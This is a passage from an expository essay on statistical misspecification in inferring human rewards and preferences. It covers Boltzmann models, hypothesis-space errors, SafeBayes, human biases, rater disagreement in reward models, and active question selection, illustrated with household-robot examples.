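
The more basic limitation is that comparing hypothesis spaces can't show that all of them are wrong. Suppose the woman protecting her body answers 40 comparisons, and 38 match the laptop objective. With β fixed at ln 19, her answers are nearly 400 million times more probable under that objective than under random choice. The laptop space would win, and the ratio wouldn't show that a better explanation was missing.

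More data can make such a win more decisive. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews results showing that, under suitable conditions, the posterior settles on the candidate closest to the process that produced the data. In the black-hole study from the previous section, Yantovski-Barth and colleagues note that the gap between models' log marginal likelihoods grows in proportion to the number of readings. Weighting by marginal likelihood would eventually put nearly all the weight on one wrong model and hide the disagreement among the others. They gave the models in each group equal weight instead. The spread between models was 2 to 20 times the average uncertainty from a single model.

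### Comparing real data with simulated data

A predictive check tests a model without comparing it to a rival. The statistician simulates datasets from the model, calculates a summary of each, and sees whether the same summary of the real data is unusual by comparison. A prior predictive check, which George Box used in 1980 to criticise models, uses simulations from the model before it is fitted to the data, while a posterior predictive check uses simulations from the fitted model.

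The difference matters because a fitted model has already adjusted to the data used to test it. Suppose a designer expects people to want a cup about 20 centimetres from a laptop, with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres between people. The designer also expects demonstrations to miss the preferred distance with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A new owner demonstrates a distance of 30 centimetres. Before learning, the model predicts 20 ± √(3² + 1²), or 20 ± 3.2. If both distributions are normal, a demonstration at least as far from 20 as hers would occur about 16 times in 10,000.

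After the update, the robot estimates that she prefers 29 centimetres and predicts that a new demonstration would be at 29 ± 1.4 centimetres. Under this prediction, 47 per cent of demonstrations would be at least as far from 29 centimetres as her actual one. The posterior check passes because the estimate has already moved most of the way to the demonstration being tested. The prior check is stricter, but only because the prior was narrow. If the designer had used a standard deviation of 30 centimetres between people, it would have passed too.

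The choice of summary also matters. In the 100 repeats in the original kitchen, the woman chose only paths B and D. The laptop objective will pass a check of the average laptop distance, because fitting β made its expected distance equal to the average in the data. But it will fail a check of how often the woman took paths A and C, because it predicts that she will sometimes take each of them. Posterior checks can therefore find an error like this one if the designer checks something that the fit did not already match to the data.

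### Holding some inputs back

Fitting the model to some inputs and testing it on others is a simple way to avoid using the data twice. This test catches a model that has memorised accidents in its training data, as the networks that learned random labels did, but it is less useful for judging flexibility. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that tests on held-out data tend to favour more flexible models as the data grow, because a large sample keeps even a complicated model from overfitting.

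Tien and colleagues' tests on robots showed that held-out inputs also fail to expose a substitute feature present in both the training and held-out data. Yantovski-Barth and colleagues make a similar objection to predictive stacking, which weights models by how well they predict held-out data. They point out that errors that offset each other can improve those predictions.

A held-out test is more informative if the held-out data come from different circumstances. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro et al., 2026), a review of the problem for physics, recommends holding out a whole energy range or experiment to test a physical theory. Cosmologists do something similar when they fit a model to radiation from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang and use it to predict the expansion rate that astronomers measure much later in the universe's history. The predicted and measured rates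 disagree, and physicists still don't know whether the theory or the measurements are at fault.

For a robot, this means fitting the reward in some kitchens and testing it in kitchens where the laptop is somewhere else. A random split of the recordings would put both kinds of kitchen in each half. No split will help if every recorded kitchen has the laptop near the person.

### When a wrong noise model favours extra features

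The marginal likelihood is supposed to protect against needless complexity. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Grünwald and van Ommen found a case where this protection failed badly. A shorter, revised version appeared in *Bayesian Analysis* in 2017.

In their main experiment, the researchers used a Bayesian program to predict an outcome from up to 50 features. Only the first four mattered, each with a weight of 0.1. The researchers tossed a coin for each data point. On tails, they drew the features at random and added noise to the weighted sum to get the outcome. On heads, they set every feature and the outcome to zero. The program compared models that used no features, one feature, two features and so on, all built on the assumption that the noise was equally large everywhere.

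This assumption was false because half the points had no noise. But the program's options included the correct weights, and therefore the true relationship between features and outcome. The points at zero lay exactly where that relationship predicted.

The program nevertheless gave most of its probability to models with many irrelevant features, and its predictions were poor and overconfident. Allowing 100 features made the results worse, and the program needed far more data to recover. In a control experiment with equal noise everywhere, it performed very well, and the additional 50 features made almost no difference. In these experiments, the penalty for complexity therefore worked only when the noise model was right.

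This happens because Bayesian prediction averages over candidates. Many complicated candidates can agree at zero and disagree elsewhere, so their average gives precise predictions at zero and vague ones elsewhere, which resembles the real pattern of noise. No single candidate in the program's list could represent that pattern, so the mixture got a better probability score than the best individual model. The extra features raised the marginal likelihood by imitating the noise, but they made the program worse at learning the relationship it was supposed to learn.

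To repair this, Grünwald and van Ommen reduce the influence of the data with an exponent η, called the learning rate:

P(θ | data, η) ∝ P(data | θ)^η P(θ).

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the program learns nothing. The SafeBayes method tries 25 values of η from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it predicts every data point from the earlier ones and adds up the losses. It then keeps the η with the lowest total.

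SafeBayes works because of the loss it uses to choose η. Ordinary Bayesian scoring averages the candidates' probabilities and then takes the logarithm, whereas SafeBayes takes the logarithm for each candidate and then averages. Suppose two equally probable candidates give the next outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, the same as if both had given it 0.5. The SafeBayes loss is −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1)/2 ≈ 1.20. SafeBayes therefore penalises disagreement between candidates, which the program could exploit under the ordinary score. When the researchers chose η by the ordinary score instead, it stayed near 1 and didn't help.

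In these experiments, SafeBayes predicted much better than the standard method when the noise model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. Other common ways to choose a model, including AIC, BIC and cross-validation, also had serious problems with these data. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to be "evil", and say that further study is needed to find out whether similar failures occur in real data.

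The result matters for reward inference because the Boltzmann model with a single β also makes an assumption about noise. If a person is precise in some situations and careless in others, a marginal likelihood might favour extra features for a reason unrelated to what she wants. The robot studies did not test this.

Lowering the learning rate η doesn't add a missing objective to the hypothesis space either. Jewson groups SafeBayes with other methods that give the data less weight to widen the posterior. With a fixed list of candidates, η multiplies every log-likelihood equally, so the best-fitting candidate stays the same. A robot that has confused the laptop with the person's body would become less certain of the laptop objective, but that would still be its best guess.

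### Recent diagnostics and what they can detect

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues conclude that no diagnostic can confirm that a model is right. A test can show only that the model's predictions are distinguishable from the data. A model that reproduces the data through the wrong process will pass, as the laptop objective does when the laptop is always next to the person.

They recommend combining several tests that are sensitive to different errors. In a classifier two-sample test, for example, a program learns to distinguish real data from data the model has simulated. If it succeeds more often than chance, the model is wrong somewhere. This test requires no guess about where the error is, but the classifier may be detecting a difference too small to matter. Other tests measure how far apart the two sets of data are, which gives a better idea of the size of the error.

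Yantovski-Barth and colleagues instead ask how much a known mismatch changes the answer. They estimate how the inferred mass of the black hole would respond to small changes in each part of the data. They then replace a suspect part of the model with a more flexible version and convert the resulting change in predictions into an error in the mass. This took 512 extra simulations for each model and data set, compared with about a million for the original analysis. They warn that large corrections need checking with a full new analysis, and the method requires researchers to suspect the right part of the model.

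Physicists also use closure tests, in which they generate artificial data from a known truth and check that their method recovers it. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe a variation particularly suited to expressive hypothesis spaces, in which they generate data from several theories and measure how much of each difference the fitted model absorbs. This replaces Bronars's random shopper with people who have definite goals that the model does not include.

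A robot's designer could simulate owners who care about distance from their bodies and leave that feature out of the robot's hypothesis space. By varying how often the laptop objective matches the owners' choices, she would learn that the warning works only when the match is weak (less than about 62 per cent of the time in the previous section's comparisons). She could repeat this with each feature she knows about, but she can't simulate a preference that hasn't occurred to her. Bobu and colleagues made a small-scale comparison of this kind when they calculated β̂ for the same pushes under different sets of features.

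Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If a correct model has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it will fail at least one 64 per cent of the time. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend considering how plausible an error is before changing the model to remove it. They also describe blind analysis, in which physicists hide the final result from themselves until they have finished adjusting the model, so they can't stop adjusting it when they get the answer they hoped for.

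Even when a model really does fail, it is rarely clear which part of it caused the failure. In 2011 the OPERA experiment recorded neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The discrepancy was real, but a fault in the timing equipment had caused it.

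## What else ends up in the noise term

A robot with low confidence in every objective is in much the same position as the OPERA physicists. The observations don't fit the model, but any of the model's several parts could be wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a wrong hypothesis space from a wrong Boltzmann model.

The Boltzmann model makes assumptions about a person beyond what she wants. It assumes that she knows what each action will lead to, has considered every option on the robot's list, and makes mistakes at random, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. If any of these assumptions is false, her behaviour can look poor under every objective, including the right one.

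Suppose a robot measures only efficiency, and a woman carries her cup along the longer of two routes on eight evenings out of ten. The best-fitting β is 0, which could have several explanations.

| Why she takes the longer route | What is wrong in the model | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It keeps the cup away from her body | The hypothesis space | A new feature |
| She thinks a chair blocks the short route | Her assumed beliefs | Telling her the chair has gone |
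| She has never noticed the short route | The list of options | Showing it to her |
| She got used to it when the table stood elsewhere | The rule for how she chooses | Taking the short route for her |

Her objective is missing from the hypothesis space only in the first row. In the other rows she would be happy with an efficient route, and a designer who added a feature for her body would give the robot a preference she doesn't have.

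A robot can respond sensibly to low confidence without knowing the cause, if all it does is learn less from the input. Bobu and colleagues tested this response. But when the hypothesis space is fine, the robot ends up ignoring someone it could have understood. A designer who wants to repair the model also needs to know the cause, because it determines which part to repair.

### Twelve people lowering a cup

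The cause of a poor fit can be hard to identify. When people demonstrated keeping a cup close to the table, the robot had the right feature, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked poorly explained until the researchers pooled all 12.

Bobu and colleagues say that the gradual descent is more natural for people and that such demonstrations appear noisy to the robot. But most of the participants shared this habit, so it is not noise in the usual sense, and averaging over 12 people can't remove it. Pooling still worked because none of the other 18 weightings explained the gradual paths better than the right one did. With an added feature for smoothness, the robot might have concluded that people wanted smooth motion and cared less about the table.

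That conclusion might even have been correct, but the recorded paths fit several explanations. The participants may have wanted a smooth descent for its own sake, in which case the low confidence after one demonstration correctly indicated a missing objective. They may have understood "close to the table" differently from the designer, or they may never have thought of dropping the cup straight down.

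According to the paper, the same difficulty should arise with other features that people find hard to demonstrate, such as the total energy of a system or a feature that a complex program has learned from data. As designers replace hand-written features with learned ones, more demonstrations may look noisy for this reason.

### Any behaviour fits any objective

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how she pursues it. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a function that turns a reward into a policy, which is a rule giving her action in every situation. The proof assumes that an observer knows the whole policy, π = p(R), but not R or p, so a shortage of data can't explain the result.

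For any reward, some planner produces the woman's policy π, because a planner can output π regardless of the reward. She keeps the cup away from her body, but she might want to spill coffee on herself if her planner doesn't depend on what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that a robot unable to rule out any reward has no safe policy. Whatever the robot does, there is a reward under which it loses at least half of the maximum possible loss.

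A planner that ignores its input is absurd, and the usual way to exclude absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. Unfortunately, several absurd explanations are about as simple as possible:

- She wants nothing, and her planner always outputs π.
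- Her reward is 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Her reward is −1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these takes only a few more lines of code than π itself. And any explanation (p, R) that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to produce π, because running the planner on the reward outputs π. So for some small constant c,

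K(absurd explanation) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(p, R) + 2c.

No explanation that fits can be much simpler than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation is considerably more complex, because it has to include the strength of each of her biases. They point out, among other reasons, that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people disagree about which answers to some well-known gambling puzzles are rational. The first result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is a single character. The proof covers languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

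A separate part of the argument doesn't need the conjecture. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward what p would do with its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program. So an explanation in which the woman wants the exact opposite of what she really wants, and acts to get as little of it as possible, is about as simple as the right one.

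The Boltzmann model has this symmetry too. Its probabilities depend on the product βθ, so changing the sign of both β and θ leaves every prediction the same. The robot never considers the reversed explanation because its designer allows only non-negative values of β. In effect, the designer assumes that people choose better options at least as often as worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, meaning that they define roughly rational behaviour and cannot be learned from observation. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share such assumptions.

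This limits what diverse inputs can do. They can rule out objectives once the designer has settled on a planner, but if any planner is allowed, even knowing what a person would do in every situation doesn't determine her objective. No real designer would allow every planner. In practice, the problem arises among plausible planners that differ by a single human bias.

### Why bias is harder to remove than noise

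Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. This is anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards an irrelevant number.

Suppose a woman would offer $40 for a lamp, on average, if nobody mentioned a number. When she first hears a random number s between 0 and 99, her offer in dollars is

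0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × s + random error,

where the error has a standard deviation of 5. An observer might consider three explanations.

| Explanation | What the lamp is worth to her | How she makes an offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | A fixed amount | Its worth, plus random error |
| Bias | $40 | The number pulls her offer, plus random error |
| Unusual preference | More when the number is higher | Its worth, plus random error |

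The noise explanation fits best with a worth of $41.90 and an error of $7.64. Even then, it can't account for the link between the numbers and the offers, so after 20 offers the data will typically be nearly 5,000 times more probable under either of the other two explanations. Those two predict the same distribution for every offer, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same however many offers the observer sees.

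They aren't obviously different in simplicity either, since both contain the same formula in different places. Assuming that any complicated pattern must be a bias wouldn't help, because the same formula would describe an ordinary preference if s were the day's temperature and she were buying ice cream. We interpret the two cases differently because we know that heat is a reason to want ice cream and that two random digits aren't a reason to want a lamp.

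Bias doesn't always reduce confidence. If the shop assistant always mentions 90, her offers will average $50 with an error of only $5, and the noise explanation will fit them perfectly. The bias instead shifts the estimate of what she wants. Averaging removes random error from that estimate but makes the observer more certain of a figure that is off by $10.

### Wrong accounts that predict well

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Anyone who knows that people commonly underestimate how long a task will take will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. A learner that allows only for random error has no reason to prefer this explanation to one in which the student overestimated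 the work and wanted to finish even later.

Assuming the wrong bias can be just as misleading. If the learner attributes the student's behaviour to overvaluing immediate pleasure, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. Shah and colleagues remark that nobody would want an AI system to delete their draft so that they could enjoy writing it again. They cite Steinhardt and Evans (2017) for the warning that inference under a wrong model of human error can go arbitrarily badly.

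Procrastination shows how this affects a confidence estimate. Suppose a student has six days for a tedious job and does it on the last one. The learner considers two possible objectives, getting the job done and avoiding it. Each day, the action that suits an objective scores 1 under that objective and the other action scores 0. With β fixed at ln 9, the learner expects her to take the suitable action 90 per cent of the time. Five days of delay then raise the odds that she wants to avoid the job to 9⁵ = 59,049 to 1. When she does it on the sixth day, the odds fall only to 6,561 to 1.

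Estimating β makes the learner less certain but doesn't produce a warning. The best explanation is now that she didn't want to do the job and slipped once in six days, which gives β̂ = ln 5 ≈ 1.6, well above the earlier threshold of 0.5. The hypothesis space contained the right objective, but the model of how she chooses was wrong, and the learner inferred a wrong objective plus slight noise.

The danger grows with the length of a person's plans. Suppose a pianist practises scales on 59 evenings and gives a concert on the sixtieth. A model in which she enjoys scales for their own sake predicts 59 of the 60 evenings correctly. A model in which she is preparing for the concert, but which wrongly predicts rest on two evenings, gets only 58 right. A learner that picks the more accurate model will help her play more scales and assign no value to the concert.

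### Options the person never considered

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in bright packaging and doesn't notice the dull packet beside it, which is cheaper and holds more peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses this example to introduce errors in the choice set, the list of options from which a person chose.

The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over that list. If the shopper saw only one packet, the sum has a single term, so the probability of her choice is exp(βr)/exp(βr) = 1 whatever she wants, and her purchase is no evidence of her preferences. But a robot with both packets on its list will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If she makes the same purchase every week, the robot's estimate of β will rise.

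Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulated grids where a route to the goal could cross patches of lava. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration available to her, and the robot's hypotheses included her true reward. The robot was wrong only about which demonstrations she could have given.

Some mismatches left the robot too sure of its conclusions and others left it too unsure, but most did little damage. The median regret, meaning the reward lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one, was zero in each of the five classes of mismatch. The exception, on average, was a class in which the lists only partly overlapped and the best demonstration was on the robot's list but not on the person's. Freedman and colleagues found a mean regret of 2.06 in that class, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list also contained everything on the person's. A few extreme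 cases produced most of the 2.06 average, since the standard deviation was 6.4 over 24 trials.

In one of those cases, the person could give only two demonstrations, both poor, and she chose the one that crossed slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and crossed less lava than hers. The robot inferred that she liked lava and long routes, when she disliked both.

The researchers also tried a more realistic error. Their simulated person assumed that a demonstration had to end at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal". She therefore gave a long demonstration that crossed lava, although a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal would have earned more reward. The robot ended up less certain than it should have been and mostly wrong, with a regret of 0.67.

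If a person does something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can immediately detect that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, because most of the harmful cases in their simulations involved options missing from the robot's list. But a long list includes more options that people never think of, as in the supermarket. The 1,500 planned paths that Bobu and colleagues used for comparison were also a guess about what people consider, and many of them may never have occurred to someone holding a robot arm for the first time.

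### Disagreement between people

Developers of language models usually fit a single reward model to comparisons made by many people, so the noise term includes differences between people as well as each person's own inconsistency.

Suppose that in one population, 60 per cent of raters always prefer response A and 40 per cent always prefer response B, while in another, every rater picks A 60 per cent of the time. In both cases, the fitted reward for A is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the reward for B.

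| | Two camps | One undecided population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in favour of A | 60% | 60% |
| Two different people agree | 52% | 52% |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 100% | 52% |

The 52 per cent is 0.6² + 0.4², the chance that two independent answers match. Asking the same raters again will tell the two populations apart, but hiring more raters won't, because agreement between different people is the same in both. If 20 undecided raters answered the question twice, the chance that all 20 would repeat their first answer is about two in a million, provided they aren't answering from memory.

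Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gave a general account of this problem by defining hidden context as anything that affects a person's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. If u(a, z) is the value of response a in hidden context z, the probability that the data favour a over b is the share of contexts in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), with ties counting one half. The context might be the rater's identity, the instructions she was given, or a random error in her judgement. Ordinary noise is therefore one kind of hidden context in this framework, and you can't tell from a pooled percentage which kind produced it.

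The paper proves that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks each response by its average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that doesn't account for how much anyone cares. In one of the paper's examples, most users of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college come from high-income families. These users prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to leave that information out.

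Suppose 80 per cent of users mildly prefer the other content, by 1 point, and 20 per cent need the grant information, by 10 points. Including the information is better by 1.2 points on average, but the comparisons go 80 to 20 against it. This gives a fitted difference of ln 4 ≈ 1.4. With β scaled as before, confidence is high enough to avoid a warning, and the learner treats the poorer students' answers as slight noise.

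As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. They applied this to a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without showing the models which was which. The predicted ranges revealed where the two goals conflicted. A wide range is useful because it shows that something is missing or random, but it doesn't identify what.

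Researchers still treat disagreement in conflicting ways. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) counts the comparisons its method flags as noise, and estimates that they make up nearly 50 per cent of some public datasets. If half the answers in a two-way choice were reversed at random, the data would be no more informative than coin tosses. A figure that high may therefore include much real disagreement, and the paper notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more of it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) instead argues that disagreement can come from ambiguous wording, personal interpretation or different values, and that pooling the answers determines which of these a model can still learn.

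Other work tries to separate error from disagreement before training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes answers that contradict themselves and models the remaining differences as matters of judgement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets with several ratings of each comparison, so a model can learn, for example, that 60 per cent of people preferred A. This keeps more information than a majority vote, but the same 60 per cent could come from two opposed camps or from one undecided population.

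Better instructions help up to a point. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that reward models improved substantially when trained on carefully verified comparisons, but it described some preferences as "inherently ill-defined or non-universal" even with structured instructions.

### What happens when people rate the same thing twice

Few preference datasets record the same person's answer to the same question more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found two that come close. In one of them, PRISM, they looked at 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or 20 per cent.

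The figure for the other dataset, PluriHarms, was 36 per cent, but this overstates the inconsistency. It came from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them the two prompts differed in how harmful they were. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another.

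In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved identical text. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of these the person had no real preference to report. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed another 14 cases to preferences that people had made up on the spot. All these cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so they can't be used to estimate how common such answers are overall.

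In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters also scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Random error around a shared opinion shouldn't produce this pattern. Part of it may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

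The paper points out that repeating questions can't distinguish raters who have different values from raters who interpret the instructions differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will repeat the same answers next month, so they will seem to have different values, although they might agree completely if the instructions were clearer. Telling these cases apart requires asking raters what they understood or analysing how their answers to several questions fit together.

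Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a richer noise model could account for all of this, for example by giving each rater her own level of error. They accept that such models exist, but argue that the causes call for different treatment, and a developer can't distinguish them using a single error term. The developer should discard an answer with no preference behind it, rewrite a question that people read in different ways, and keep a disagreement about values.

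### Learning how people err

Inference can still work, because designers know something about people. Knowing a person's specific bias can even help. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who must decide whether to pass near a hole to reach a reward. A rational person would stay away from the hole whichever reward she preferred, so an observer would learn nothing about her preference from her choice. An optimist takes the chance and heads for the reward she prefers, but this helps only an observer who knows she is an optimist.

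Shah and colleagues tried to account for biases that nobody has identified by learning the planner from data. They trained a neural network to predict what a demonstrator will do given a map and a reward, then searched for the reward that best explained the demonstrator's behaviour on new maps. The simulated demonstrators included some that looked only a few steps ahead, some that misjudged risks and some that gave in to nearby temptations.

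The method needs two assumptions to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The first is that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. It still doesn't rule out a planner that has the opposite reward and minimizes it. The second assumption is therefore either that the person is close to optimal, or that the learner already knows her reward in some tasks and can study her errors there.

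Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss "dwarfed" the benefit, even when the learner knew some of the rewards. A slightly wrong model with exact planning did better. Shah and colleagues expected their algorithms to improve as networks did, so the size of that loss in 2019 is weak evidence about current systems. Even with better networks, the algorithms would still need the assumptions.

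Another approach is to work out which errors about human behaviour are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate compared three common assumptions about how people choose. A learner that assumes perfect choices can't tolerate any error in that assumption. The Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of error, meaning that the learned reward still leads to the right behaviour. A third model, maximal causal entropy, falls between them.

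A single choice between three options shows where the tolerance comes from. If the learner can give each option any reward, the best Boltzmann fit at β = 1 sets each reward to the logarithm of how often the person chose that option, plus a constant. If she takes the best option 50 per cent of the time, the next 30 per cent and the worst 20 per cent, the learner will rank them correctly even if her mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. But if habit leads her to take the second-best option most often, the learner will rank that one first.

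The tolerance therefore covers people who err in many different ways, as long as their errors don't make a worse option their most likely choice. The anchored buyer and the student who puts things off can both fail that condition. Skalse and Abate's result also concerns errors about how people choose, so it doesn't apply when the objective itself is missing from the hypothesis space. The Boltzmann model's tolerance also makes its errors harder to detect, because it can accommodate any choice by lowering β, whereas a single bad choice contradicts a model of perfect choice.

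## Whether the learner can ask for the inputs that would expose it

People mostly demonstrate tasks in their own kitchen, with the laptop where it usually stands, so somebody has to choose more diverse inputs. Bobu and colleagues hoped the robot could choose them. Robots can already choose their own questions through active learning, but the usual rule for choosing leads them away from the questions that could show their whole hypothesis space to be wrong.

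### Questions that only separate the candidates

In active preference learning, the robot shows a person two paths and asks which she prefers. The standard method picks the pair with the greatest expected information gain:

gain = H(θ) − E[H(θ | answer)].

H is entropy, which measures how widely the robot spreads its probability over the candidates, and E averages over the answers the robot expects. The gain is large when the candidates predict different answers and zero when they all predict the same one.

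In an earlier example, a person's first two answers implied positive weights on both efficiency and distance from the laptop. Her third answer contradicted this when she chose a path that was worse on both counts to protect her body. A robot choosing its own questions would never have asked the third, because every weighting consistent with the first two answers predicts that she will refuse the worse path, so the expected information gain is zero.

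Any robot that treats answers as exact and discards candidates that predict them wrongly can keep asking questions with positive gain without ever running out of candidates. A question has positive gain only if the surviving candidates disagree about the answer, so whichever of the two possible answers the person gives, at least one survivor predicted it and remains. Cover's formula doesn't rule this out, because it counts answer patterns for comparisons chosen without regard to earlier answers.

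The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, so no answer rules out a candidate completely, but the robot still prefers questions on which the candidates disagree. Suppose an efficiency objective and a laptop objective are equally probable, and each predicts its preferred path with 90 per cent confidence. If they disagree about a pair of paths, asking about that pair has an expected information gain of 0.53 bits. The robot gives each answer a probability of one half, so neither would be unexpected. If they agree about a pair, the expected gain is zero, even though five unexpected answers in a row to such questions would have a probability of 1 in 100,000 under either objective.

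A designer could make these questions worth asking by treating β as unknown. If the robot assigns equal probability to β = 0 and to a β at which people take the better path 95 per cent of the time, asking about a pair of paths on which both objectives agree has an expected information gain of 0.21 bits. But the gain shrinks after a run of answers that match the robot's predictions, and such a run will occur if one of its objectives is a good substitute for the missing one.

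### A straight line that never looks at the middle

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Generalization Analysis for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, studied this weakness in experiments where a learner decides which readings to take. In their simplest test, the true relationship is

y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x²

plus a little noise, and the learner fits a straight line. It takes ten readings, and its predictions then have to be accurate for values of x spread evenly between −4 and 4.

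For a straight-line model with constant noise, the reading with the highest expected gain is always at one end of the range, because the candidate lines spread furthest apart there. The gain doesn't depend on the values already observed, so no result can send the learner elsewhere. In a noise-free example, the learner measures −15 at x = −4 and 1 at x = 4, and fits the line y = 2x − 7. This line is wrong by 8 at x = 0, but the learner never takes a reading there. The lack-of-fit test can't detect the error, because a line can always pass exactly through the averages at two inputs.

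The best available line for this range is about y = 2x − 1.67, with a mean squared error of 5.7. The learner's line has an error of 34.1. Tang and colleagues divide such errors into three parts:

error = E[(f̄ − f\*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f\*)(f̂ − f̄)].

Here f\* is the true curve, f̄ is the best function the model contains, f̂ is the one the learner fitted, and E averages over the situations in which the learner will make predictions. The first part is the 5.7 that no choice of readings can remove. The second, 28.4 here, comes from fitting a line other than the best one. The third is zero in this example, but in general it can increase or reduce the total, depending on whether the other two errors point in the same direction.

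The paper proposes two changes to the way a learner chooses readings. One favours representative readings, meaning readings that resemble the situations where the model will be used. It multiplies the expected gain of a reading x by

1 − λ D(readings including x) / D(readings so far),

where D measures the distance between the readings and those situations, and λ controls how much that distance matters.

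The other favours what the paper calls de-amplifying readings. These are taken where the best available function lies between the fitted function and the truth, so they pull the fit toward the best function. In the example, x = 0 is such a place, because the truth is 1, the best line gives −1.67 and the fitted line gives −7. At x = 4, the fitted line is exactly right and the best line is too high, so another reading there would only hold the fit in place.

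The learner knows neither the truth nor the best line, so Tang and colleagues train a second function to fit the readings while differing from the first. The learner then prefers places where the two functions are far apart. Tang and colleagues argue that a large enough gap between the fitted function and the best line guarantees a de-amplifying reading, but the size of the gap doesn't determine whether the two errors have the same sign. If the fitted function gives 10, the best line gives −1 and the truth is 0, the gap is 11 and the errors have opposite signs. The case for this rule therefore rests on the experiments.

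In 20 runs with the straight-line model, choosing readings by information gain alone gave larger errors than choosing them at random. Adding the term for representative readings gave smaller errors than random choice, and adding both terms gave the smallest. With a quadratic model, which contains the true curve, all the methods ended up with similar errors, so using information gain alone increased errors only when the model was wrong.

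The improvements depended on the settings. With a cubic term added to the true curve and λ set to 0.25, both new methods did worse than random choice. In two further tests, on locating sound sources and predicting drug levels in blood, the full method did best at some settings and worse than random choice at others. Tang and colleagues leave a systematic way to choose the settings to future work.

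Their learner also has access to the test distribution and is designed to predict well on it, rather than to discover that its model is wrong. For a household robot, representative questions would be comparisons drawn from the kitchen as it normally is. If avoiding the laptop and avoiding the person's body recommend different paths in 5 per cent of those comparisons, 40 random questions have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one such case. Random sampling is therefore better than a rule that avoids these cases, but if the laptop is always by the person's chair, representative questions won't be diverse enough to separate the two explanations.

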